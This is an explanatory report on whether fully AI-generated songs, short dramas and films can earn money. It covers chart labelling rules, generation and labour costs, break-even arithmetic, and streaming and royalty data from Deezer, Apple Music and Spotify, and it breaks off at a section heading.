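# The economics of AI-generated entertainment: can fully synthetic films and music find paying audiences?

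## What counts as AI-generated entertainment, and how does entertainment earn money?

AI-generated entertainment is music, film and serial drama whose sound or pictures are made by generative models. These programs learn from large collections of existing recordings or footage and produce new material from a written instruction, or prompt. A song generator such as Suno returns a finished track, with singing and instruments, in seconds. Video models such as Vidu, from the Chinese company Shengshu, produce shots that an editor can cut into a film. Whether such works can support a business depends heavily on how songs and films earned money before AI.

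### From AI-assisted to fully synthetic

An AI-assisted work is one that people mainly perform or film, with AI doing some of the tasks. For example, *The American Experiment*, a five-episode Netflix documentary with the actor Martin Sheen as the voice of George Washington, includes 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). Such use is already routine. Netflix said in July 2026 that its production partners had used generative AI on 300 of its titles since January, mostly in post-production, the editing and effects work after filming.

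A fully synthetic work is a song, series or film whose sound or pictures AI models generate, even if people wrote the prompts, chose among the results and edited them. One example is *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science-fiction feature that opened in Chinese cinemas in October 2026. All its characters are original digital figures, not copies of real actors. Its producer, Bona Film Group, says the film still took nearly 100 people over two years to make, Lang (2026) reports in *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) writes in *首部！国产AI超写实电影上院线了* that they produced more than 1.2 million base images.

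A lot of music is harder to classify. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created the fictional singer Xania Monet. Jones writes the lyrics, adds prompts for speed and instruments, and uses Suno to generate the voice. "Lyrics are a hundred percent me," she says in an interview reported by Sithathu (2025). The recordings are fully synthetic under the definition above because a model generates the vocals, but a listener who loves the lyrics is responding to something a person wrote. A remake of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" is also hard to classify. People wrote the song decades ago, and an Australian producer remade it with AI-generated vocals and drums. The remake had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 by late August 2026, according to *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026).

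The record industry classifies a track as AI-generated based on its performance. WIN's *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* sets out two voluntary labels that eight music organisations agreed on in July 2026. A track is "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or most of the creative elements of the recording, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. It is "AI-Assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments and AI supplied some of the rest. The labels do not cover lyrics or composition. The Australian trade body ARIA (2026) applies the same test to its charts. Since 31 August 2026, it has excluded tracks with a generated lead vocal but allowed generated backing vocals under a human singer. Excluded tracks can still earn money because the rule does not affect royalties, radio play or distribution. ARIA expects it to become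 harder to judge what is "substantially human made" before it becomes easier. Spotify's "AI Persona" label indicates whether the artist is a real person, more than how the songs were made (Fortune, 2026).

Steve Canfield gives a practical reason for leaving out the writing in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). A generated performance leaves acoustic traces that software can detect, but a generated chord progression or second verse does not. The omission has already caused a dispute. In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the international record industry body, barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart as mainly AI-generated, and the team behind it responded by pointing to its human songwriters. The North American societies that collect songwriters' royalties, ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, have told writers not to register wholly AI-made songs but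 accept partly AI-made ones. If Jones's account of her method is accurate, the record labels would count a Xania Monet song as AI-generated, while the songwriting societies would accept it for registration.

Film has a similar dividing line, which does cover writing. For the next Academy Awards, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS* (2026) restricts the acting categories to roles that humans demonstrably performed, and the writing categories to screenplays by human authors. The Academy has not banned AI from the rest of a production. Such a ban would be hard to apply if *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) is right about current practice.

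*Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) places each task in a work separately on a continuum from human to machine control, so one film may combine live acting with wholly generated backgrounds. This describes how people work better than any two-way split does. For questions of money, though, a single dividing line is useful, and sound and pictures are a sensible place to draw it because singing, playing, acting and filming are the expensive labour that generative models can replace.

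### What kind of good a song or a film is

Most of the money spent on a film is spent before anyone sees it. Bona says it spent more than RMB10 million (about $1.5 million) on *Sanxingdui*, and it would have spent the same whether the film sold one ticket or ten million. Sending the finished file to one more cinema or phone costs next to nothing. Economists call the initial spending the first-copy cost, and it explains why scale matters so much in entertainment. Netflix can consider spending up to $20 billion on content in 2026 because it spreads the cost of each series across all its subscribers. AI reduces the first-copy cost but makes little difference to the cost of further copies, which digital distribution had already brought close to zero.

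Buyers cannot judge a song without hearing it or a film without watching it, so they learn what it was worth to them only after spending the money or time. People choose among such products, called experience goods, by relying on hints such as a familiar performer, a trailer, a chart position or a friend's recommendation. Much of a promotion budget goes on supplying those hints. A new synthetic singer has no reputation, and the news that AI made the work is itself a hint. In a July 2026 study by the data company Luminate, cited by Hypebot, 38% of Americans said generative AI made them less interested in a piece of music, while 28% said it made them more interested. The difficulty is much greater for cinema films than for streamed songs, because a streaming subscriber can try an unknown song for thirty seconds at no extra charge, while a cinemagoer has to buy the ticket first.

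Earnings are also very uneven. A few hits bring in most of the money and most titles earn little, so an average across all titles describes hardly any of them. Nobody is good at predicting which titles will be hits. *Niu Lai*, a crudely animated Chinese feature by the director Xin Yumeng and his mother, the screenwriter Sun Lifang, took roughly RMB7,700 ($1,150) in its first ten days in August 2026. After clips of its stiff animation and bizarre performances spread online, people went to see it together, and the gross climbed to RMB64.29 million, or nearly $10 million. *Sanxingdui* opened in October with more than 10,000 screenings scheduled for its first day and had taken RMB1.21 million by its fourth. Lang declines to draw a rule about AI from the two films, which seems right because two films are too few to support one. They do show how poorly budget, polish and number of screens can predict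 sales. Studios and record companies cope by backing many titles and letting the occasional hit pay for the failures.

### How the money arrives

The simplest arrangement is a direct sale. Someone buys a cinema ticket or a download, the cinema or online shop keeps part of the price, and the rest goes to the distributor and producer.

Subscriptions tie payment less closely to individual works. A music service collects a monthly fee, puts part of its revenue into a royalty pool, and usually divides the pool among rights holders in proportion to streams. A video service more often pays the producer an agreed fee for a title, which may stay the same however many people watch. Netflix, for example, took in $12.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its subscribers did not choose which series their fees would fund.

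With advertising, people watch or listen for free and advertisers pay to reach them. Each person usually brings in little money, so this model needs very large audiences or works that are very cheap to make. Short dramas, which are phone serials with episodes of about one to three minutes, have popularised another model called pay-per-episode. An app gives away the opening episodes and charges viewers to unlock the rest. Viewers can sample the story before paying, which partly solves the problem of buying entertainment without knowing whether they will like it.

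Finally, companies charge for the tools. Suno's paying customers subscribe to make songs. Their subscriptions are revenue from AI music, but each customer may be the only person who ever hears the songs they make. Strong sales of a song generator are therefore weak evidence that anyone will pay to listen to its songs.

### An audience and a paying audience

A paying audience consists of people whose use of a work brings in money, through a purchase, a share of their subscription or the advertising they see. It includes people who listen on a free service with advertisements, but not people who watch pirated copies. People who laughed at clips of *Niu Lai* became part of its paying audience only if they bought a ticket.

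Popularity figures often blur the distinction. Breaking Rust, an AI country act whose creator has never come forward, attracted over 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*. In 2025 its song "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's chart of country download sales. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026), though headlines about a number-one hit suggest a mass of buyers. At around a dollar per download, a thousand sales bring in about a thousand dollars before the shop takes its share. Stream counts can mislead further because of streaming fraud, in which someone runs bots or paid accounts to collect royalties on plays that have no audience.

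A large, real audience may bring in little money. Xania Monet's catalogue had reportedly reached 44.4 million US streams when Complex put the corresponding income at just over $52,000. That is a little more than a dollar per thousand streams, although the two figures may not cover the same period. Human musicians also earn very little per stream, so the low rate alone doesn't show that AI music does badly. Whether $52,000 is a good return depends on what the songs cost.

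### The break-even condition

A work pays for itself when

audience × revenue per person × producer's share > cost of making the work + cost of promoting it.

The audience is everyone who watches or listens to the work. Revenue per person is the average across that whole audience, including people who bring in nothing. The producer's share is the fraction of revenue left after cinemas, shops, streaming services and distributors take theirs. The cost of making the work includes the hours people spend writing prompts and sorting through the results.

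Suppose a song costs $50 to generate and $450 to promote. The average listener plays it ten times, and each play brings in half a cent of subscription and advertising money, or 5 cents per listener. The producer keeps 60% of that, which is 3 cents. The song breaks even at $500 ÷ $0.03, or about 16,700 listeners. A studio recording that cost $10,000 to make, with the same promotion, would need about 348,000. Reducing the $50 generation cost further would help little, because even if generation were free, the producer would still need 15,000 listeners to recover the promotion cost.

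An invented film might cost $1 million to generate and $1 million to promote. If tickets sell for $8 and the producer receives 40% of the price, or $3.20, the film needs 625,000 ticket buyers to break even. If the producer had shot it with actors for $20 million and spent the same amount on promotion, it would need nearly 6.6 million. Each ticket buyer earns the film's producer as much as a hundred listeners earn the song's producer, but has to risk $8 on a film they have not seen. The producer might instead sell the film to a streaming service for a flat $2.5 million. The fee then replaces the left-hand side of the condition, so the producer makes a profit before anyone watches the film, and the streaming service bears the risk that nobody will.

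Because hits are rare, a producer also has to meet the condition across everything they release. A hundred songs like the invented one cost $50,000. If ninety-nine of them find no listeners, the last needs about 1.67 million listeners to cover the cost of all hundred.

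## What does it cost to make a song, series or film with AI?

A generated song of about three minutes costs less than ten US cents, and a minute of good generated video costs about $13. These prices cover only the raw output. A producer throws much of it away, pays people to choose and repair the rest, and then has to find an audience.

### Making a song

To make a song with Google's Lyria 3 Pro, a user writes the lyrics or asks the model for them, then describes the style, tempo and structure in a prompt. The model generates a recording of up to 184 seconds, including vocals. Google charged $0.08 per song in August 2026, according to invideo's *Google Lyria Explained* (2026). Pika, which resells access to the model, lists a price of $0.064 per song on its product page, *Lyria 3 Pro*.

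A song's maker can't use Lyria to correct only a weak second verse. The maker has to change the prompt and generate the whole song again, so most of the remaining work is listening. A hundred versions cost $8 at Google's price. Hearing each one once takes about five hours, which comes to $102 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The maker may then trim or mix the chosen version in ordinary audio software, and still has to release and promote it.

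### Making a drama episode

A drama needs many more decisions. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes how Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, eastern China, makes one. Staff type the word "script" into an in-house system, which draws on online trends and popular dramas to produce an outline within seconds. A team leader checks the outline before the system produces dialogue and a storyboard, the shot-by-shot plan of the episode. A separate model assesses the project on more than ten criteria, including whether the cliffhanger is strong enough.

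Artists then decide what the characters look like. At Qidian, they tested costumes for a female lead and adjusted her skin and lighting with prompts such as "preserve natural imperfections". The studio keeps a library of images of characters, locations and objects for later scenes. Such images help keep a character's face the same from shot to shot. Seedance 2.5, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, accepts up to 30 reference images per request, along with video and audio clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

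The prompt for a scene resembles instructions to a camera crew. One prompt used at Qidian described a 15-second scene in a watch repair shop, specifying the camera, the lenses, and a three-second shot of a man lunging for a pocket watch. Seedance 2.5 can generate up to 30 seconds of video with sound at a time.

Someone then has to choose among the generated clips. The creator of *Fei Yao Zai*, a series about Chinese spirits and monsters, tried one shot of a moving scroll 40 to 50 times, 张岑晏 (2026) reports in *《归墟》《非妖哉》接连出圈*. Foyege, a Chinese creator known for reworking *Harry Potter*, often runs the same prompt repeatedly to find the performance he wants, so not every clip he rejects is a failure. He compares this to asking an actor to cry and getting a dozen versions. He also spends more on performances than on keeping the characters consistent, 张宇琦 (2026) reports in *爆款AI短剧单集生成费用500至1600元*.

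Seedance 2.5 can edit a selected part of a clip without regenerating the rest, but some faults require changing the story. 罗文利 (2026) reports in *成本千万替掉三亿实拍，国内首部AI电影来了* that Bona's team wanted a woman to hug a boy in *Sanxingdui*, but the picture blurred whenever their arms overlapped. The writers changed the scene so that she stopped and the two looked at each other. Groups of reviewers later checked the film frame by frame, because flaws that nobody notices on a phone are obvious in a cinema.

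People also do much of the editing and some of the sound. For the short film *Huo Qubing*, a three-person team joined many of the shots by hand and filmed some close-ups with a camera, according to Xinhua's *단 3명이 65만원으로 작품 한 편 뚝딱* (2026). *Fei Yao Zai* has professional voice actors, although one person did most of the other work.

Promotion can cost more than all of this. According to 王智远's *AI漫剧的老板们在给算力打工* (2026), Chinese producers commonly say that about 70 of every 100 yuan a drama takes in goes to promotion and that the maker keeps less than 10. These are unaudited rules of thumb from the trade.

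### The cost of a finished minute

For each minute that reaches the audience,

cost = (price of a generated minute ÷ share of generated material kept) + (human hours × wage) + promotion.

ByteDance's cloud business charges 0.99 yuan a second for Seedance 2.5 flash, a faster version of its main video model, at the modest resolution of 720p. That is about 34% below the price of Seedance 2.5 itself, according to 凤凰网's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026). The main model therefore costs about 1.5 yuan a second, or 90 yuan ($13.50) a minute. The share kept changes the cost far more than the choice between the two models does:

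| Share kept | Minutes generated per finished minute | Cost with Seedance 2.5 flash (yuan) | Cost with Seedance 2.5 (yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 | 59 | 90 |
| 50% | 2 | 119 | 180 |
| 25% | 4 | 238 | 360 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 475 | 720 |
| 5% | 20 | 1,188 | 1,800 |

There are few reliable figures for the share of generated material that producers keep. The DoNews column *1.6 亿播放赚 39 万* estimates that a usable five-second shot usually takes seven or eight attempts, which means keeping about 13%. It also says 70% to 80% is wasted, which would mean keeping 20% to 30%, so both estimates are rough. The team behind *Huo Qubing* generated 1,700 images for 90 usable shots, or about 5%, but still images cost much less than video.

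A producer can avoid some of the waste by settling how the characters look in still images, testing movement at low resolution on a home computer and enlarging only the clips that work. The columnist claims this cuts the cost of a shot from over 20 yuan to less than one. The method requires a graphics card costing at least 15,000 yuan and the skill to run the software.

A drama made from good AI-generated clips may still be bad. Huang Qiang, a vice president of Kunlun Tech, a Chinese internet company with a short-drama business, said in November 2026 that attempts to turn 100 generated clips into one good drama had never succeeded more than 20% of the time, according to Xinhua's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). He blamed the way production is organised, not the models. If a company scraps every failed batch, a 20% success rate means paying for five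 batches, or 500 clips, per good drama. This is one executive's account, and he did not define "good", but it suggests that the cost of a single successful series leaves out a lot of spending on failed attempts.

Lower prices for AI video have not always reduced producers' bills. In September 2025 Google cut the price of Veo 3 video with sound from $0.75 to $0.40 a second, according to The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half* (2025). Seedance 2.5 now costs about $0.22 a second, but that is more than its predecessor, Seedance 2.0, for which 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线* implies a price of about one yuan a second in June. Producers have been buying better footage, and some cloud companies raised their prices in April 2026. Yicai Global's *Making Money From AI Comic Dramas Gets Harder as Platform Payouts Shrink* (2026) reports that computing costs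 per episode have risen from 17 yuan to between 80 and 100.

Human hours are the easiest part of the formula to leave out. Foyege pays 500 to 1,600 yuan an episode for AI generation, but he also works more than ten hours a day. A Yan, an office worker who turned to AI video, makes three-minute episodes for 1,000 to 2,000 yuan each. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) reports that he first spent two months producing almost nothing usable. People in the trade told 王智远 that a watchable animated drama usually takes three to five people one to two weeks.

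### What *Guixu* cost

*Guixu*, a Chinese science-fiction series about the end of the world, is a well-documented hit made by one person. Jiang Lan, who had left a job at an e-commerce company, made 12 episodes of about eight minutes each and spent about 2,000 yuan per finished minute on computing. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) puts the investment at roughly 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000.

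The computing alone accounts for almost all of that:

12 episodes × 8 minutes × 2,000 yuan = 192,000 yuan.

The two figures do not confirm each other. In an earlier interview in 华龙网's *90后奶爸离职手搓AI短剧《归墟》 爆火后说“别全职入局* (2026), Jiang gave the cost per minute, and the reporter used it to calculate a total of nearly 200,000 yuan. The total therefore includes little, if any, of Jiang's own labour.

Jiang wrote prompts of one or two thousand characters for scenes lasting a few seconds, and kept correcting fights in which the model put people in the wrong places. Each episode took at least a week. His old job paid close to 200,000 yuan a year, so twelve weeks at that salary would add about 46,000 yuan to the cost. If he worked on the series full time for the five months it had been running, his time would add about 83,000. Including his labor, the series would cost about 2,500 to 2,900 yuan a minute,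 which is up to 45% more than the headline figure but still very low for a series full of monsters and battles.

Jiang's computing bill also gives an estimate of how much footage he discarded. The main Seedance models cost roughly 60 to 90 yuan per generated minute in 2026. At that price, the 2,000 yuan he spent per finished minute would buy 22 to 33 minutes of footage. The estimate is rough because neither article says which models or settings he paid for.

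### Series, features and live action compared

The cost of a finished minute varies more than a thousandfold among AI works:

| Work | Cost per finished minute (yuan) | Basis | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 20-minute animated drama by one person | 86 | Reported production cost | Yicai Global |
| Mass-produced AI animated drama | 400 | Trade estimate, October 2026 | 王智远 |
| Premium AI short drama | 800–1,500 | Trade estimate, November 2026 | Yicai Global |
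| *Guixu* | 2,000 | Computing only | Xinhua |
| Live-action short drama | 8,000–15,000 | Ten times the premium AI cost | Xinhua |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | At least 100,000 | Producers' minimum budget | Chen (2026), in *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* |
| Live-action version of *Sanxingdui* | At least 3,000,000 | Producer's estimate | 罗文利 |

The live-action drama figure is approximate. Xinhua reports that premium AI dramas cost about a tenth as much as equivalent live-action ones in the first quarter of 2026, and the figure comes from applying that ratio to November prices.

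A minute of *Sanxingdui* cost at least 50 times as much as a minute of *Guixu*, and several times as much as a minute of live-action short drama. Labour accounts for much of the difference. Chen reports that the team divided the work among 17 professional functions, assembled more than 100 versions of the whole film, and substantially reworked it at least five times, partly because better models kept appearing and making the old shots look worse. About half the shots in the trailers from March and May are not in the final film.

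Even the reported budget of 10 million yuan looks low. The producers say in Geekmovie's interview *博纳花两年、投千万，趟出第一部AI院线长片* (2026) that 70 to 80 people worked on the film for more than two years. Seventy people working full-time for two years would be 140 years of work. Ten million yuan would pay for that at only about 71,000 yuan ($10,700) per person per year, with nothing left for computing. Either many people worked part-time or the film cost well over 10 million. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) puts production costs in the tens of millions, against takings of about 1.8 million in three weeks.

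How much AI saved depends on what the film is compared with. Jiang Defu, its chief producer, says a live-action film on the same scale would have cost at least 300 million yuan, 30 times the AI film's minimum budget. But Bona had already shelved a live-action version, partly because of the expense. Jiang also says many small and medium-sized Chinese cinema films cost about as much as *Sanxingdui*. AI made it possible to produce spectacle on a small film's budget, which helps producers of science fiction much more than producers of family dramas set in one flat.

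### Baumol's cost disease

*Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, explains why live performance keeps getting more expensive. A Schubert quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did in Schubert's lifetime. A factory worker produces far more in an hour than one did then, so factories can raise wages without raising prices. Orchestras and theatres have to raise wages too, or their performers will eventually leave for better-paid work, but they get no extra output in return, so the cost of a concert rises relative to the cost of a car. If factory productivity and all wages grow by 2% a year, the labour cost of a car stays the same, while that of a concert doubles in about 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

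Baumol and Bowen compared London's Drury Lane theatre in the 1770s with the Royal Shakespeare Theatre in the 1960s. The cost of a performance had risen almost fourteenfold, while prices in general had risen about sixfold.

Recording and film let one performance reach millions of people, but making the first copy still took actors and a crew, who did not become much more productive. AI generation reduces that labour. Trade quotes for an AI-made animated drama fell from 15,000 yuan a minute in 2024 to about 1,000 in 2025, and by October 2026 the cheapest kind cost 400. Part of that fall reflects lower quality, but premium work still costs only about 1,000 yuan a minute.

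In *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (1985), Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff described how cost disease can return in products such as television, which combine an input whose cost keeps falling with labour that cannot be sped up. As the input gets cheaper, labour comes to make up nearly all of the total cost, which then rises much as it does for a concert.

For songs, people's time already appears to cost more than generation, since paying someone to listen for an hour costs far more than generating an hour of music. For video, generation still costs more. Labour's share of the cost of mass-produced AI dramas fell from about 60% at the start of 2026 to between 30% and 40% by October, according to 王智远, while computing became the largest expense. Generating 20 minutes of footage to get one usable minute costs as much as 1,800 yuan, while paying someone to watch it costs about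 17 yuan at an assumed wage of 50 yuan an hour. If video became as cheap to generate as music, the time people spend watching, choosing and recording voices would determine the cost.

Promotion is expensive because producers bid against one another for a limited amount of attention. When generation gets cheaper for all of them, they all have more money left to bid.

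## Do people listen to AI-generated music, and what does it earn?

Songs are the cheapest synthetic entertainment to make, and people now upload them in enormous numbers. The French streaming service Deezer has the longest-running public count. Since January 2025, it has used a detector that checks new tracks for the faint, usually inaudible traces that song generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound.

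### Uploads and plays on Deezer

Deezer received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) covers the rise from the start. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*, give earlier daily counts.

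| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | 1–3% |

The newest figures are in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In October 2026, Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and they still drew 1–3% of streams.

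Uploads of music that isn't AI-generated have hardly changed, so AI songs have so far added to human ones rather than replacing them. The January 2025 figures imply about 90,000 such uploads a day, and the November figures imply about 97,000. At the June 2026 peak, there were at most about 90,000.

Most of the plays are fake. Deezer classed up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, and it pays no royalties on them. If the same proportion held in 2026, people's own listening to AI tracks would be:

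1% × 15% = 0.15% of all streams, at the low end

3% × 15% = 0.45% of all streams, at the high end.

If 85% of the plays of AI-generated music on Deezer are fraudulent, the genuine ones make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on the service, or between one in 670 and one in 220. The real share could be higher, because 85% is the most fraud Deezer found. In November 2025 the company put fraud at up to 70%, and at that rate the range for 2026 would be 0.3% to 0.9%. In the November figures, AI-generated music made up 0.5% of plays, and if 30% of those were genuine, the share was 0.15%. The genuine share may therefore have stayed flat since then or risen as much as sixfold, and Deezer's rounded figures are too imprecise to show which.

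AI music makes up half of uploads but less than 1% of plays. Comparing these figures also makes it look worse than it is, because every upload is new, while listeners divide their plays among decades of older songs. A new track by an unknown human singer usually gets few plays too.

The estimate depends on the detector's accuracy. Deezer says it misses about two AI tracks in every 1,000, but *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) found that uploaders can easily fool it by compressing a track or shifting its pitch. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a major record company's finding that AI tracks with millions of plays were not labelled as AI on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Tidal or Deezer, although Deezer labelled most consistently. Missing a few hits would distort the estimate more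 than missing thousands of tracks that nobody plays.

Deezer also counts only fully generated tracks. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says AI-assisted tracks are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why so few people play them. Comparing Deezer with services that have other rules helps check that explanation.

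### Apple Music, Tidal and Spotify

Apple Music has its own detection software and reports a similar gap. Its head, Oliver Schusser, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but made up less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. Apple's open letter in May, covered in Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*, put their share of plays at "significantly less than 1%".

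Tidal, a smaller service, has announced figures only for uploads. Giella (2026) reports in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* that wholly AI-generated tracks made up 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before the service's announcement in late November 2026, and more than 60% on 6 November. From 9 December, Tidal will reject and remove such tracks. The available figures for YouTube are view counts for individual acts, which don't measure AI's share of all listening there.

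Spotify has been vaguer. In September 2025 its executive Sam Duboff described engagement with fully generated tracks as "minimal", according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*. The best numbers on Spotify come from Wu and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who took data on about 185 million Spotify tracks and matched songs released since January 2024 with Deezer's AI labels. They then collected Spotify's play counts for January to May 2026 and worked out each track's share of the royalty pool.

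AI music earned about 0.3% of royalties each month, or roughly $13.4 million over the five months. That share falls in the middle of the estimate for genuine listening on Deezer. The two figures agree partly because both rely on Deezer's detector, but Apple reached a similar figure with its own. The Spotify estimate probably leaves out most songs released in 2026, because the researchers' weekly release data ends in November 2025. They also suspect that bots inflated the plays of some of the most successful AI artists, which would push the estimate up.

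About 93% of the AI tracks and 67.5% of human-made tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays over the five months, too few to earn anything under Spotify's rules. The gap widens at higher play counts. Human-made tracks were ten times as likely as AI tracks to reach 100,000 plays and about a hundred times as likely to reach 10 million.

Of the AI tracks that earned anything, 76.5% earned less than $10, and only 1,632 earned more than $1,000. Averaged over all the AI tracks in the data, the $13.4 million comes to about $1.50 each. But making and releasing a song costs only about two cents in Suno subscription and annual distribution fees, if the uploader uses the full allowance and counts their own time as free. At that cost, a person can keep uploading songs that almost nobody hears and still make a profit after one modest success.

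Among recent releases, AI music does much better than its share of royalties suggests. Wu and colleagues counted songs that drew at least 6,000 plays a month, enough to earn about $200 a year. AI artists released 8,475 such songs in the latest month examined, while human musicians were releasing about 72,000 a month in late 2025, so roughly one in ten was AI-generated. But AI tracks made up nearly half of the new releases that the researchers could classify, so each was only about a seventh as likely as a human-made track to reach that threshold.

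### The acts that found listeners

Some AI acts have larger audiences than many human musicians. Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* credits Enlly Blue, a synthetic singer of 1950s-style blues apparently created by someone named Thong Viet, with 95.2 million Spotify streams and estimates that they earned $380,800. The leaked record company report found Enlly Blue's music labelled as AI on some services but not on others, so many of those listeners may not have known it was AI-generated.

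SlopTracker, a website that follows AI acts on Spotify, estimates that the country act Breaking Rust may have earned more than $297,000 from its ten biggest songs, according to Bandwagon Asia's *This site exposes how AI artists are cashing in on Spotify*. This estimate is better evidence of an audience than the act's number one on the country download chart. A song can enter that chart with about a thousand sales, which bring in only as much as 250,000 streams at $0.004 each, a tiny fraction of Enlly Blue's total. A streaming list is harder to climb because songs need many more plays. The song by Jacub that the Swedish record industry excluded from the national chart had topped a Spotify list in Sweden.

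Xania Monet, the singer whose lyrics Telisha Jones writes, has also had radio play and a record deal. MusicRadar's *Meet the AI 'artist' that's earning four times the average wage* reports estimated Spotify earnings of £50,021 by late 2025. The deal with Hallwood Media was worth several million dollars, according to Billboard reporting cited in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. Kapwing mentions bids of around $3 million and says labels became less keen once it was clear that Jones's use of Suno might compromise the rights to the music. At $0.004 a stream, earning back $3 million would take 750 million streams, about 17 times the 44.4 million US streams reported for Monet's catalogue. Hallwood may be counting on other income, but either way the price reflects what it hopes people will pay in future.

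Kapwing's most widely quoted figures are estimated earnings for the ten biggest AI music acts on each platform. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* reports about $2.38 million from 595 million Spotify streams and $3.7 million from 1.75 billion YouTube views. Kapwing had no royalty statements, so it multiplied lifetime plays by $0.004 on Spotify and by $2.12 per thousand views on YouTube. Spotify has no fixed rate per stream, so the estimate could be far off. At the roughly $1.17 per thousand streams implied by Xania Monet's reported income, the Spotify total would be about $700,000.

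Kapwing also sells AI editing tools, so it has a reason to publicise successful AI creators. Its list includes some doubtful cases. BOI WHAT adds AI-generated SpongeBob voices to metalcore that a human musician wrote and performed. Cherry 葵 Nightcore, who says she makes her remixes with ordinary music software, accounts for about $2 million, more than half of the YouTube total. Another $652,000 comes from Masters of Prophecy, a Suno-based rock act whose channel went from under 300 subscribers to over 100,000 in one day without posting anything new. Without those two channels, the YouTube total is about $1 million.

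The famous acts also seem to receive only a small part of the money. SlopTracker estimated that 50 AI artists together earned about $312,000 a month on Spotify, while the Chicago estimate for all AI music is about $2.7 million a month. The estimates may cover different months, and SlopTracker's list took only an hour to compile, but the gap is large.

### What listeners say they want

Americans became less positive about AI in music during 2025, according to surveys by the entertainment data company Luminate. Net interest, the share of people who were positive minus the share who were negative, fell from -13% in May to -20% in November, Michigan Public reported. The fall was especially clear among young people. About a third of people were indifferent. Luminate did not ask why views had changed, but its analyst Audrey Schomer suggests that musicians' campaigns, worries about jobs and general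 weariness with AI may all have contributed. In Luminate's July 2026 figures, 38% of people were less interested and 28% were more interested, a net of -10%. That looks like a recovery, but a difference in the question could also explain it.

Deezer's own survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), found that the share of streaming users who would try a fully AI-generated song out of curiosity fell from 66% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of all respondents who said they had never heard one fell from 39% to 32%. Opinion worsened most in the United States, where 37% called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year, compared with 61% in Brazil. The survey's headline finding was that 80% of people want AI music labeled, which benefits Deezer commercially because it sells its detection software to other companies.

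Streaming users may have more AI-generated music in their playlists than they think. In the same survey, 74% of them thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. These were not the people who answered the survey, but the difference is too big to dismiss. Deezer's finding is also compatible with the low listening figures, because one AI song in a library of several hundred would account for very little of a person's listening.

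Sound quality is unlikely to be the main obstacle for AI music. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, people did worse than random guessing, which would succeed about one time in eight, so they must often have mistaken the AI songs for human ones. Experiments can test whether labelling a song as AI-generated changes how much listeners value it.

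### Have listeners rejected it, or have the services held it back?

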